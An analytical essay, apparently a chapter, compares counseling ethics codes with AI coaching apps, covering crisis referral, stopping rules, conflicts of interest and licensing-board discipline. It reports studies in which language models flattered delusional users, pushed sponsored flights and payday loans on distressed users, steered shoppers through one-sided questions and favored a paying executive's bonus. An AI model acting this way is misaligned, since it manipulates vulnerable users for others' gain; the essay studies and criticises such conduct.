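### Do language models recognize a crisis?

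An AI coach has to recognize that someone is in danger before it can refer them. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested language models on prompts involving suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations and mania. They reviewed ten manuals and guidelines for therapists to find out what good care requires, then put the main points in the models' instructions to give the models the best chance of doing well.

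The models still responded inappropriately to some of these conditions. In particular, they encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Larger and newer models had the same problem. Seven of the ten documents advise therapists to redirect clients, for example by challenging their thinking when appropriate. A model that has learned to agree with users will redirect them badly, even if it never pushes a goal of its own.

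Moore and colleagues tested models available by April 2025 and warn against treating their experiments as a benchmark, so the results may not apply to current models. Newer tests should also use long conversations, because in the MindEth-Bench tests of October 2026, GPT-5.5 broke professional rules far more often over a whole conversation than in its first reply. A model might respond well to a clear statement about suicide and still miss a user's hints over several weeks.

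The documents that Moore and colleagues reviewed also describe help that no conversation can provide. Nine cover managing medication, seven cover help with housing, and five call for hospitalizing a client when necessary. An AI coach would therefore need people to hand users over to, even if it recognized every crisis.

### From a hotline number to a person

AI systems can involve other people in several ways, and these tell the company very different amounts about what happened.

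| What the system does | What the company knows afterward |
|---|---|
| Displays a hotline number | The number appeared on the screen |
| Offers a button that starts a call or chat | Whether the user pressed it |
| Alerts a relative or staff member | Whether the alert went out, and perhaps whether someone opened it |
| Waits until a person confirms reaching the user | Whether someone has taken over |

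Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's ChatGPT account. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. This goes further than showing the teenager a crisis line number. But a parent may be asleep or may be contributing to the teenager's distress, and an alert doesn't show that anyone has spoken to the teenager.

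Therabot, the chatbot in the Dartmouth trial, came closer to a full handover because staff called or texted users after a crisis alert. However, Moore and colleagues note that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. It therefore provides little evidence of how well the arrangement would work for the people most likely to need it.

A large service would need many more staff. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. If staff spent 20 minutes on each person, the work would take 400,000 hours a week, or 10,000 people working full time. Local crisis services would have to do most of this work, and many are already busy.

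The workload looks much more manageable for a smaller company. At the same rate, a coach with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 such people a week, requiring 50 hours of work. The company would need several employees to cover nights and weekends, but it could hardly call the task impossible.

### A stopping rule for the drinking coach

An AI coach could also have a workable equivalent of the duty to end counseling that isn't helping. Suppose a user of the drinking coach has 28 drinks a week and wants to get down to 14. The coach records this goal at the start, in the user's own words, and each week calculates

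Progress = (starting drinks − current drinks) / (starting drinks − goal)

If a user who wants to cut down from 28 drinks a week to 14 has 26 in the sixth week, progress is (28 − 26) / (28 − 14), or about 14%. The company could decide in advance that the coach should stop working alone and recommend a person if progress is below 25% after six weeks, or if the user drinks more than the starting level for two consecutive weeks. These thresholds are examples, and a company would have to test them, because people forget to count some drinks and a single event such as a wedding can raise a week's total.

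The rule must also apply when the user succeeds. Once the user has gone from 28 drinks a week to their goal of 14, their progress is 100%, so the coach should congratulate them and end its daily messages. If the company had secretly substituted its own goal of zero, the same user's progress would be (28 − 14) / (28 − 0), or 50%, and the coach would continue. An auditor could detect the substitution by comparing the two calculations, without reading any conversations.

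If a user doesn't have a goal yet, the coach could ask each week whether they feel closer to a decision, and recommend talking to a person if the answer is still no after six weeks. It should also ask all users from time to time whether the goal is still theirs.

The recommendation should name a counselor or clinic that has agreed to take the company's users and has room for them. With the user's permission, the coach would send the drinking record and the user's original statement of the goal rather than its own summary, which might pass on the coach's bias, as a counselor's letter can. The handover would be complete only when the recipient confirmed an appointment and the user confirmed it had taken place.

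Problems beyond the coach's competence need a separate rule that applies immediately, not after six weeks. People who drink heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so a user who reports shaking or confusion after stopping needs urgent medical care. This is more likely to happen if the coach has been pressing for abstinence. The company should also list the problems its coach is not allowed to handle and test whether the coach recognizes them when users bring them up indirectly.

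A user may refuse a referral. A human counselor who lacks the competence to help must then end the relationship. If an app did the same, the user might move to a general-purpose chatbot that has no record of the failed attempt. The American Counseling Association's draft also forbids counselors to abandon clients and requires them to help arrange further care when necessary. The app could continue as a simple drinking diary, with emergency information but no coaching, and offer a referral again after a month.

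### Too many referrals or too few

A company that fears lawsuits may refer almost everyone as a precaution, but users who see a hotline number whenever they mention feeling low will learn to ignore the number or stop saying how they feel. Some will feel that the coach is getting rid of them. Users may also have nowhere to go, since only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, according to figures cited by Moore and colleagues. Sending people with minor problems to clinics would lengthen the wait for everyone else.

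Tobriner's argument for accepting unnecessary warnings applies best when a life is at stake and an unnecessary warning would do little harm. It would justify asking a user directly about suicide after an ambiguous remark, but it would hardly justify calling the police. If a user is merely making slow progress, the coach could offer a single conversation with a counselor before recommending a full course of treatment.

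Commercial pressure mostly discourages referral and ending care, because a subscription service loses revenue when it sends a user elsewhere or tells a satisfied user that the work is finished. Counselors in private practice have the same conflict of interest, though each has only a few dozen clients and may have a waiting list. A company can also test thousands of messages to see which ones keep people subscribed, and the most effective may be those that make users feel they still need help.

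Moore and colleagues write that companies rarely enforce policies against using their models as therapists because they could lose users by doing so. They also describe interviewees who said they spent too much time with chatbots and found the constant acceptance almost addictive. An AI coach could keep such users just by never suggesting that they might be finished, without pushing any particular view about drinking.

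A regulator could require companies to report how many users met their own goals and left, how many triggered the stopping rule, and how many of those saw a person within two weeks. Companies would have some incentive to set easy goals, so the regulator would need to compare a sample of these goals with what users first wrote. Paying staff to keep subscribers while asking them to make referrals would undermine the arrangement. A company could instead charge a fixed price for a twelve-week program, so it would earn nothing extra by keeping a user who was done in eight.

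## Boundary rules and conflicts of interest

Charging a fixed price for a coaching program removes a company's financial reason to keep a satisfied user. Boundary rules in counseling codes try to remove similar temptations by keeping a counselor's other roles and interests out of the work. The rule against value imposition directly prohibits steering clients toward the counselor's own values.

### What counselors may not do

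Clients tell counselors things that their families may not know, and many come to depend on the counselor's approval. This makes it hard for them to refuse a counselor who wants something. The strictest boundary rule therefore bans sexual or romantic relationships with current clients, their partners and their family members. It appears in both the American Counseling Association's 2014 code and its draft code. The ban on relationships with former clients lasts five years, and the draft extends it beyond that if the relationship could exploit or harm the client.

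The rules on other relationships with clients outside counseling are more flexible. Counselors may not take on friends or relatives as clients if they can't stay objective. Psychologists must avoid becoming a client's business partner, employer or friend if this could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment or exploit the client. A complete ban would be unworkable in a small town, where the only counselor may have to buy groceries from a client. The 2014 counseling code allows a counselor to attend a client's wedding after considering the risks and recording the reasons.

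The draft is stricter about changing roles within the professional relationship. The 2014 code allowed a counselor to move from evaluating a client to treating them if the client gave informed consent, but under the draft, counselors should avoid such changes except in exceptional circumstances. A client who remembers the counselor as an evaluator may keep giving answers meant to earn a good report, even during treatment.

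Besides the ban on referral commissions, counselors may not use the relationship to promote their own products deceptively or in ways that unduly influence vulnerable people. When the 2014 code came out, David Kaplan, then a senior official of the American Counseling Association, said the code made clear "that our clients are more important than we are."

### Removing a motive and limiting the steering

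Suppose a clinic that accepts only people who want to abstain pays the counselor in the drinking example $500 for each client the counselor refers. The ban on commissions forbids this, and a licensing board could prove the breach from a bank statement. But a counselor who sincerely believes in abstinence would reflect the same half of the client's sentence without being paid, and rules about motives don't prohibit that.

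The rule on value imposition does apply. It directs counselors to be aware of their own values, attitudes, beliefs and behaviors, to avoid imposing them, and to seek training where they are at risk of doing so. The draft keeps this wording. In the related rule on referrals, the draft directs counselors to respect clients' goals, where the 2014 version mentioned their diversity. This is a small improvement, because a counselor can write down a client's goal and a board can later read it.

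Proving a breach would still be difficult. A client would have to show that the counselor held a particular value and pressed it against the client's wishes. The counselor could reply that abstinence is safer for heavy drinkers, which is a clinical judgment as well as a value. A client whom the counselor has persuaded has no reason to complain. A breach is easiest to prove when the counselor announces the plan, as Jennifer Keeton did when she said she would try to change gay clients.

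A pattern across clients would be better evidence. Suppose a clinic randomly assigns undecided drinkers to its counselors, and about half of them eventually decide to stop. If 18 or more of one counselor's 20 clients decide to stop, luck is an unlikely explanation:

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000

The three numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways that exactly 18, 19 or 20 of the clients could choose to stop. In practice, clinics rarely assign clients at random, and no one could tell from the pattern which of the 18 would have chosen differently with another counselor.

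A company could make this comparison much more easily by randomly assigning undecided users to two versions of its coach and seeing what they decide. If both versions favor abstinence equally, though, the comparison will show no difference.

### Steering through questions

Even a complete transcript may not reveal whose preference won. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows this with simulated shoppers choosing between two products. Each shopper gives three features different weights, which add up to 1, and the value of a product is

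Value = sum of (weight × feature score / 10) − (price − lowest price) / 400

In one example, headphones A cost $103 and headphones B cost $114. A scores 9 on a feature that the assistant never asks about, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. B scores 4 on that feature, 10 on comfort and 6 on battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more.

| Shopper | Weight on the unasked feature | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Value of A | Value of B |
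|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

Both shoppers truthfully answer "comfort", so both get B. The transcripts are identical, but only the second shopper got the better product.

Li then had a language model, GPT-6 Sol, write the questions in 40 test cases. A separate system that wasn't told which product was sponsored made the recommendations. It recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time when the questions were neutral. This rate did not change when GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should remain helpful. When GPT-6 Sol was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. The one-sided question made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

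An AI judge read 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor choices for the shopper. When asked to check whether the question covered the real tradeoff, the judge marked all 20 as failing. The test was small and synthetic, used an invented measure of value, and made the harmful instruction explicit. It still suggests a practical way to check for value imposition, by listing the choices open to the client and looking for any the helper never asked about. For example, "Which bothers you more, the hangovers or the cost?" is a fair question, but a drinking coach that asks only such questions will never learn how much the user enjoys the evening drink.

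### Motivational interviewing as a sales method

A diamond company once advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it understand how to get people to buy its diamonds. Miller and Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing (MI), responded in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that MI is for helpers whose main concern is the client's wellbeing. They wrote that nobody should use it to sell products or to get people to do something "that benefits the provider".

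*Ethical Challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) notes that Miller and Rollnick's textbooks consistently give sales as an example of an inappropriate setting for motivational interviewing (MI). Their 2009 article, *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not*, also rejected the idea that MI is a trick for getting people to do what they don't want to do.

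The rule makes more sense as one about the purpose of the conversation. Taken literally, it would be too broad, because a counselor paid by the hour benefits whenever a client books another session. Miller and Rollnick cannot enforce it, since anyone can read their textbook and no law reserves the method for counselors.

In 2025, Kong and Moon tested whether language models would follow this rule. They asked five models to use MI to sell products, some neutral and some harmful, and two people rated 150 of the responses. The models generally complied with the request when the product was neutral. They followed the rule better after the researchers added a prompt about the ethics of MI.

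Compliance with requests to sell neutral products is the more important result. Diamonds are harmless, but Miller and Rollnick objected specifically to selling them. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests could still write a warm, reflective sales conversation about a mattress. The ethics prompt is also a weak safeguard, since the company that wants the sale usually writes the model's instructions.

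### Newer tests of models with something to sell

Kong and Moon's models are now old, and newer tests examine what a model does when its operator has a commercial interest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. When helping a user book a flight, most of the models recommended the sponsored option, although it cost about twice as much.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. Each model's instructions mentioned a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500–700. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%.

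In another test, more relevant to coaching, the user described being in financial distress to a model instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The open-weight models promoted these loans in 958 of 1,000 conversations and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that only warned against the loans. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

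In the flight test, users could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the others. A user of the drinking coach could ask it to compare stopping, cutting down and carrying on as before. But people have to suspect steering before they think to ask for a comparison, and most don't notice it.

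Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how rarely they do. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers each chose an e-book to receive from a real catalog. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

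| How sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked higher in an ordinary search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

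The last column shows what percentage of the books readers named as promoted were actually promoted, and readers who noticed no bias count as zero. The labels made little difference to what people chose, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Most readers also stood by their choice after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who preferred the book to a $1 bonus fell by only about five percentage points.

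Choosing a free e-book is a minor decision, and people may hold firmer views about their drinking, but a coach has months to influence them. The result also means that a company can't show that its coach respected users' goals by pointing out that users are happy with their decisions.

### Advertising, affiliate sales and users' disclosures

These conflicts already arise in commercial products. Maier and colleagues note that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. At the time, the company said ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. That would separate the ads from the advice, much as a counselor's code is meant to, but keeping ads away from sensitive topics depends on the company recognizing when, for example, a conversation about wine has become one about drinking too much.

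Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots allows a chatbot to advertise a product during a conversation only if it clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship or business connection. The company may not use what people type to choose which product to advertise to them or how to present it. It also may not use their messages to decide whether to show them an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself.

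Given the e-book results, the labels will probably have less effect than the limits on using people's messages. A chatbot that answers a user's doubts about a supplement is arguably using those doubts to tailor the ad, so under a strict reading, the law would bar it from selling through conversation at all. A fixed banner would still be legal. However, the law's advertising limits explicitly do not prevent a chatbot from recommending a particular licensed professional. This makes sense for referrals, but it may let a company collect a fee for each one, which counselors are not allowed to do.

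The Utah law also bars companies from selling or sharing users' messages and identifiable health information. It makes exceptions for sharing with a health care provider or insurer if the user agrees or asks, and with contractors who help run the service. For example, a company could not legally sell a list of users who worry about their drinking to a liquor store or a rehabilitation clinic.

The risk also exists when the counselors are human. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission required the online counseling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared users' health data with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising, after promising to keep it private. Investigators could establish where the data went without reading any therapy sessions.

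None of these limits affect a coach that pushes abstinence, because abstinence is not a product. If the company also sold alcohol-free wine, Utah could require it to label the ad for the wine, but could not require it to label the month of one-sided reflections that made the user want the wine.

### Rewards for time spent

A company can build a conflict of interest into the model itself. Suppose it trains the drinking coach with this reward:

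Reward = progress toward the user's goal + 0.1 × minutes in the app

Once the user reaches the goal, the first part of the reward formula can't rise any further, but the second part still rises with every extra minute of conversation. Training would therefore favor replies that keep the user talking, perhaps by raising new worries. An auditor could find the second part by reading the formula, and the company could delete it.

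Less obvious rewards cause trouble too. In explaining the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to like agreement, but the reward seems reasonable enough that an auditor who read the training objective beforehand might well have approved it.

A company can also select for engagement without including it in the training objective, for example by testing ten versions of a coach and releasing the one with the most returning users. The auditor would therefore need the records of how the company chose between versions, as well as the training objective.

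### Companion and coach in one product

Some apps offer a character who is a friend or romantic partner, and nothing prevents that character from also coaching a user to drink less. No counselor could hold both roles. A user may underreport their drinking to please the companion, and may continue the coaching because ending it feels like ending the friendship. In the MindEth-Bench tests, language models often broke rules on professional boundaries under pressure, so instructing a model to stay professional is unlikely to be enough.

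The company could instead use separate characters with separate memories, and let users cancel either one without losing the other. This would be easy to check by using the product. Such separation would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, where someone may ask within an hour for a recipe, company on a lonely evening and advice about drinking. The most a company could reasonably do there might be to keep romantic role play out of conversations about health.

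### When an employer or insurer pays

Many users of coaching apps get them free through an employer or insurer. Third parties also pay for some counseling, and counselors may disclose information to them only with the client's authorization. When a court or employer requires someone to attend counseling, the American Counseling Association's draft tells counselors to explain beforehand what they will report and to whom.

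These rules protect the client's privacy, but the payer can still influence the client's goal. Suppose an insurer pays the coaching company $100 for each member who reports thirty days without alcohol. The company earns nothing for a member who wants to cut down from 28 drinks a week to 14 and succeeds. It therefore has a reason to steer that member toward abstinence, even if the insurer never sees the member's messages. Paying the same $100 when members reach a goal they wrote down at the start would remove most of that incentive.

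A model may also favor the payer without anyone asking it to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests in which models advised on business decisions that affected an executive's bonus. In one example, a model calculated that cancelling a research program would save $75,000 and lift projected operating income from $9.77 million to above the $9.8 million target, earning the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models could openly present the bonus as a business reason for a decision, when they should have set it aside as a conflict of interest.

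Those tests covered corporate advice, and a coaching model might behave differently, but they are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone. A coach that tells a user "Your insurer would like you to stop drinking" has disclosed the insurer's interest but may still be acting on it.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act addresses steering more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behavior. The ban applies when the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million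 or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A coach that pushed payday loans on people in financial distress could plausibly break either ban. The drinking coach probably would not, because someone who gives up alcohol will usually be healthier for it. A regulator might agree that the coach's selective reflections distort the user's decision, but would also have to find significant harm, such as a seizure after a dependent drinker stopped suddenly. The Act protects people from being manipulated into harm, while the counselors' rule on values also covers a client who is pushed toward something good for them.

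The Act's introductory text adds that the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets proper medical standards, or ordinary, lawful advertising. Without the first exception, it might be unclear whether motivational interviewing is legal. The second gives companies a fairly good defense for most sponsored recommendations.

### What human coaching bodies require

Coaching bodies have boundary rules too, and coaches also use motivational interviewing. In *Motivational Interviewing*, Passmore finished a seven-part series on the method for coaches with an article on its ethics.

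The International Coaching Federation's code forbids sexual or romantic relationships with clients and requires coaches to manage conflicts of interest. It distinguishes the client from the sponsor, who pays for the coaching, and calls for everyone to agree at the start on who will receive what information. It is more permissive than the counselors' code about referral fees, which coaches may accept if they disclose them first. Under the Global Code of Ethics, which the European Mentoring and Coaching Council shares with other bodies, members must not seek inappropriate advantage from a client, financial or otherwise.

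The federation has also published standards for AI coaching, which adapt its expectations of human coaches to software and add requirements on testing, privacy and security. Developers and corporate buyers can use the standards as a guide, but following them is voluntary. A large employer could make them binding by writing them into its contract with a coaching company. The contract could also ban affiliate income.

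### What an auditor could check

| Rule for the company | Where an auditor would look | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Take no commissions or affiliate income | Contracts and payments | Very well |
| Do not sell what users disclose | Contracts and data transfers | Very well |
| Do not reward time spent | Training objectives and records of how the company chose between versions | Fairly well |
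| Do not let the payer choose the goal | The payer's contract and the coach's instructions | Fairly well |
| Keep companion and coach apart | The product itself | Well for dedicated apps, poorly for general-purpose chatbots |
| Do not impose values | Conversations, compared with what each user wanted | Poorly, unless the company records users' goals |

The rules about money should work better for companies than for counselors. A counselor can accept cash from a clinic without leaving a record, but a company that earns affiliate income from a million users will have contracts, invoices and tax records. The company can also remove the financial motive from every conversation at once with one change to a contract or a training objective.

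An auditor would still need legal access to these documents, and a company could move the income to a subsidiary. The company could also profit from an unplanned bias, for example if an AI coach trained on marketing text recommended its owner's other products. A revenue check would catch this only if it covered the whole corporate group.

A coach could pass all of the financial checks without letting users choose their own goals. For example, a charity founded by people who lost relatives to alcohol might offer the drinking coach for free, with nothing to sell, and still have it push every user toward abstinence.

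## Complaints, discipline and lawsuits

A client who thinks a counselor pushed them toward the wrong goal can complain to the licensing board or sue, but they have to notice the counselor's influence first.

### From complaint to sanction

Complaint procedures differ between states. The Oregon Mental Health Regulatory Agency's *File a Complaint* explains Oregon's in detail. Anyone with evidence that a counselor is incompetent, impaired or breaking the rules can file a complaint, and licensed counselors must report colleagues they believe are breaking the rules. The board can also start an investigation on its own, for example after a news report.

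Staff first check whether the complaint falls within the board's authority. Carnahan and Adorjan (2025), senior staff at Ohio's board, describe its process in *Why Is This Happening?*. Many complaints never become cases because they concern someone the board doesn't license, a quarrel between neighbors or former partners, or a clinician who was merely rude. Complaints in Ohio have risen by about 65% since 2018, perhaps partly because the board replaced a downloadable form with an online one. The board can't properly investigate without the client's name and records, so anonymous complaints often lead to no action.

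In Oregon, a counselor under investigation has 21 days to respond. An investigator gathers records and interviews witnesses, and the case typically reaches the board in three to five months. Cases involving sex, boundaries or vulnerable people usually go first. If the board votes for discipline, the counselor can ask for a hearing before an independent administrative law judge. The judge proposes an order, but the board can change it or substitute its own findings, so the board that brought the case also makes the final decision. The counselor can then appeal to a court, which may take years.

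The board can issue a reprimand, impose a civil penalty, or suspend or revoke the license. Many cases end in a settlement, which may require training or supervision. Oregon reports formal discipline to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that licensing boards can check, so a counselor can't easily escape a disciplinary record by moving to another state. The client gets no compensation. If the board takes no action, the client receives a short letter saying the investigation is over.

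Suppose the client in the drinking example complains that the counselor kept pushing abstinence. The investigator asks for the file, in which the counselor wrote that the client decided to stop drinking. Without a recording, the board must weigh the client's memory against the counselor's notes.

### Suing for malpractice

Malpractice is professional negligence. To win damages, a client generally has to prove four things.

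| Element | What the client must prove | In the drinking example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The counselor had taken the client on and owed them professional care | Easy |
| Breach | The care fell below what a reasonably competent counselor would provide | Hard, because experts can testify that motivational interviewing is an accepted method |
| Causation | The breach probably caused the injury | Hard, because the client might have stopped anyway |
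| Injury | The client suffered harm that a court can compensate | Very hard if the client is now healthier, easier if stopping suddenly caused a seizure |

Causation can defeat every client even when the steering clearly worked. Take the counselor whose undecided clients chose to stop in 18 cases out of 20, when about 10 would be usual. If the extra 8 stopped because of the counselor, the chance that any particular one of the 18 did so is

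(18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

A civil court normally asks whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50%. On these numbers alone, all 18 clients would lose their cases, even though the counselor changed what 8 of them did.

A board is better placed to act because it can discipline a counselor without proof of injury. *Complaints against health professionals regarding patients' suicidal thoughts and behaviours* (Janssen, Snijders and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that malpractice claims over a suicide focus on whether the care caused the death, while the Dutch disciplinary tribunals it studied consider the professional's conduct more broadly. Those tribunals can't award money.

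### What boards punish

The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) collects reports of disciplinary actions from its members, which license psychologists in the United States and Canada. ASPPB (2026) counts 158 actions in 2025, including 12 revocations, 22 suspensions, 21 probations and 14 reprimands. The total since 1974 is 7,730.

*Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions* (Faber, Wu and Bartlett, 2023) cites an estimate of 106,000 licensed psychologists in the United States. At 158 actions a year, about one psychologist in 670 would be disciplined annually. The true US rate may be lower, because some of the actions could be Canadian and one person can face several, or higher if boards don't report every action.

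*Licensure Board Actions Against Professional Counselors* analyzed online records from 28 states and found 999 violations between 2009 and 2013. One case can involve several violations. The table compares the most common types of violation among counselors with those among psychologists.

| Psychologists, 1974–2025 | Number | Counselors, 2009–2013 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional conduct | 1,159 | Too little continuing education | 263 |
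| Sexual misconduct | 1,069 | Dual relationships | 145 |
| Negligence | 879 | Unprofessional conduct | 78 |
| Nonsexual dual relationships or boundary violations | 721 | Counseling without the proper license | 71 |
| Criminal conviction | 613 | Conviction unrelated to counseling | 59 |
| Inadequate records | 498 | Inadequate records | 43 |

*Trends in Ethical Complaints Leading to Professional Counseling Licensing Boards Disciplinary Actions* (Wilkinson, Smith and Wimberly, 2019) examined 936 disciplinary actions against counselors from 2010 to 2014. The most common violations again included failing to complete continuing education and having a dual relationship, in which the counselor is also something else to the client, such as a lover or business partner. Misrepresenting credentials was also among the most common. The two studies cover almost the same years, so they probably share many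 cases.

An earlier survey, published in 2001, asked state boards about complaints rather than discipline, and 30 states responded. Dual relationships were the most common complaint (24%), followed by incompetence (17%), professional misrepresentation (8%) and sexual relationships with clients (7%). Missing continuing education, the most common violation in the later disciplinary records, was not among the leading complaints. Clients have no way of knowing whether their counselor skipped a course, but boards can check on their own, as Oregon does through random audits.

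The share of complaints that end in discipline is harder to determine. Carnahan and Adorjan give no figure for Ohio. Janssen and colleagues found that Dutch regional tribunals upheld 29% of 255 complaints, from 71 cases, about the care of suicidal patients. This share may not apply to other kinds of complaint or to American boards, which screen cases differently.

Such complaints were also rare. In 2020, 5 of the 3,845 registered Dutch psychiatrists and 1 of the 21,950 psychologists received one. Seven of the 1,825 suicides in the Netherlands that year led to a complaint. If complaints are this rare after a death, they are probably even rarer when a client was persuaded to drink less than they wanted to.

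### Why steering is missing from the lists

Neither persuasion nor value imposition is among the ten most common reasons for disciplining psychologists, either since 1974 or in any year from 2021 to 2025. None of the 30 categories in the study of 28 states mentions them.

Open pressure on clients to adopt a counselor's values may well be uncommon, but milder steering is probably not rare. Most therapists in the 1987 survey said that their values influenced therapy, and Truax found selective responses even in Rogers's work.

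Discipline might also deter counselors, but this seems unlikely for a rule that boards seldom seem to enforce. Carnahan and Adorjan also find that many clinicians know their code of ethics only vaguely, often from colleagues. Psychologists broke even the much clearer ban on sex with clients often enough for sexual misconduct to rank second.

Boards probably record some cases of value imposition under broader categories, since they could easily classify it as unprofessional conduct, negligence or incompetence. In the psychologists' data, 76 smaller categories account for 5,627 of the 12,130 reasons given, or 46%, and one of them may cover undue influence. The records are often too brief to show what happened. Texas, for example, described a number of violations only as "dual relationships".

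The most important explanation is probably that clients don't notice steering, or see nothing wrong with it. Suppose counselors steer 1,000 clients toward goals they didn't choose, 10% of the clients realize it, 5% of those complain, and boards uphold complaints at the Dutch rate:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.29 ≈ 1.5

The first two percentages are guesses. But even if ten times as many of those who noticed complained, more than 98% of the steered clients would never appear in a disciplinary record.

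Researchers could test these explanations by reading full board orders filed under the broad categories, which would reveal cases that boards had punished under a different label. They could also ask former clients what they had wanted at the start, which might reveal some who never thought to complain.

### Are boards consistent?

A board that receives a complaint about steering may not judge it fairly. Faber and colleagues examined 65 disciplinary cases decided by Kentucky's psychology board between 2000 and 2020. Two researchers rated the harm or risk to clients in each case from 0 to 5, then compared the ratings with the punishments.

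Psychologists whose conduct was riskier tended to receive longer suspensions and probation, though the correlations were only moderate (0.38 and 0.37). Fines and hours of supervision and continuing education were not significantly related to risk. Psychologists early in their careers had to complete more continuing education than others (an average of 4.7 hours, compared with 1.8), but the other differences were not statistically significant.

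Some of this may be less unfair than it looks. Fines in Kentucky mostly reimburse the board for investigating, so they should depend partly on how long a case took. Some contributors to the study had practiced there and already thought the board was too harsh, and the researchers rated the cases themselves. A single significant result among many comparisons could also be due to chance.

The interviews are more troubling. One early-career psychologist waited five months for the board to answer her license application, then faced an investigation for practicing without a license. The investigator found her not at fault, but the board still gave her a private admonishment and made her repeat a year of supervised work. Two of the five people interviewed withdrew their permission to use the material because they feared retaliation.

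Kentucky's board has also gone too far in policing advice. It objected to a newspaper column by John Rosemond, a North Carolina psychologist who had written about parenting for decades. He sued under the First Amendment and won in 2015.

*Recent research into healthcare professions regulation* (Browne, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 81 studies covering several countries and professions. It found that penalties could vary even for similar complaints. Black and minority ethnic professionals, older men and people trained overseas were overrepresented in disciplinary proceedings. Most of the evidence was fairly weak, and few studies could show what effect regulation had.

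Appeals can protect professionals by correcting some bad decisions. In the Dutch cases, professionals won 11 of their 16 appeals, while complainants won 1 of 21. These results suggest that the first tribunals often made mistakes.

This kind of inconsistency would matter even more under a vague rule against undue influence, unless the board could judge by the client's written goal.

### Where can an AI coach's user complain?

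No licensing board handles complaints about an AI coach as it would about a counselor. Users have several other routes.

| Route | Who can use it | Who investigates | Access to conversations | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report in the app | Users | The company | The company usually has them | A correction, or nothing |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | Agency staff, if they take up the matter | Legal demands | Changes to the product, deletion of data, sometimes payments |
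| State attorney general | Anyone | State lawyers, if they take up the matter | Subpoenas and court orders | Penalties or an injunction |
| Incident database | Usually anyone, or editors working from the news | Usually nobody | Only what someone has published | A public record |
| Private lawsuit | Injured people and their families | Their lawyers | The user's own copy, then the company's records through the court | Damages, a settlement, sometimes an injunction |

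An in-app report is the quickest way to complain, and the company can change the product the same day. But the company is judging itself and generally doesn't have to tell the user what it found. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2026) reports that a user emailed Character.AI's help center in March 2025 to say that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged them to kill themselves. It is not clear from the article what the company did about the email.

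The FTC takes reports from the public but does not resolve individual complaints. When it acts, it can order more than a licensing board can. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled charges that its weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company had to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms it had built from the data. The case concerned privacy, not what the app had encouraged children to do.

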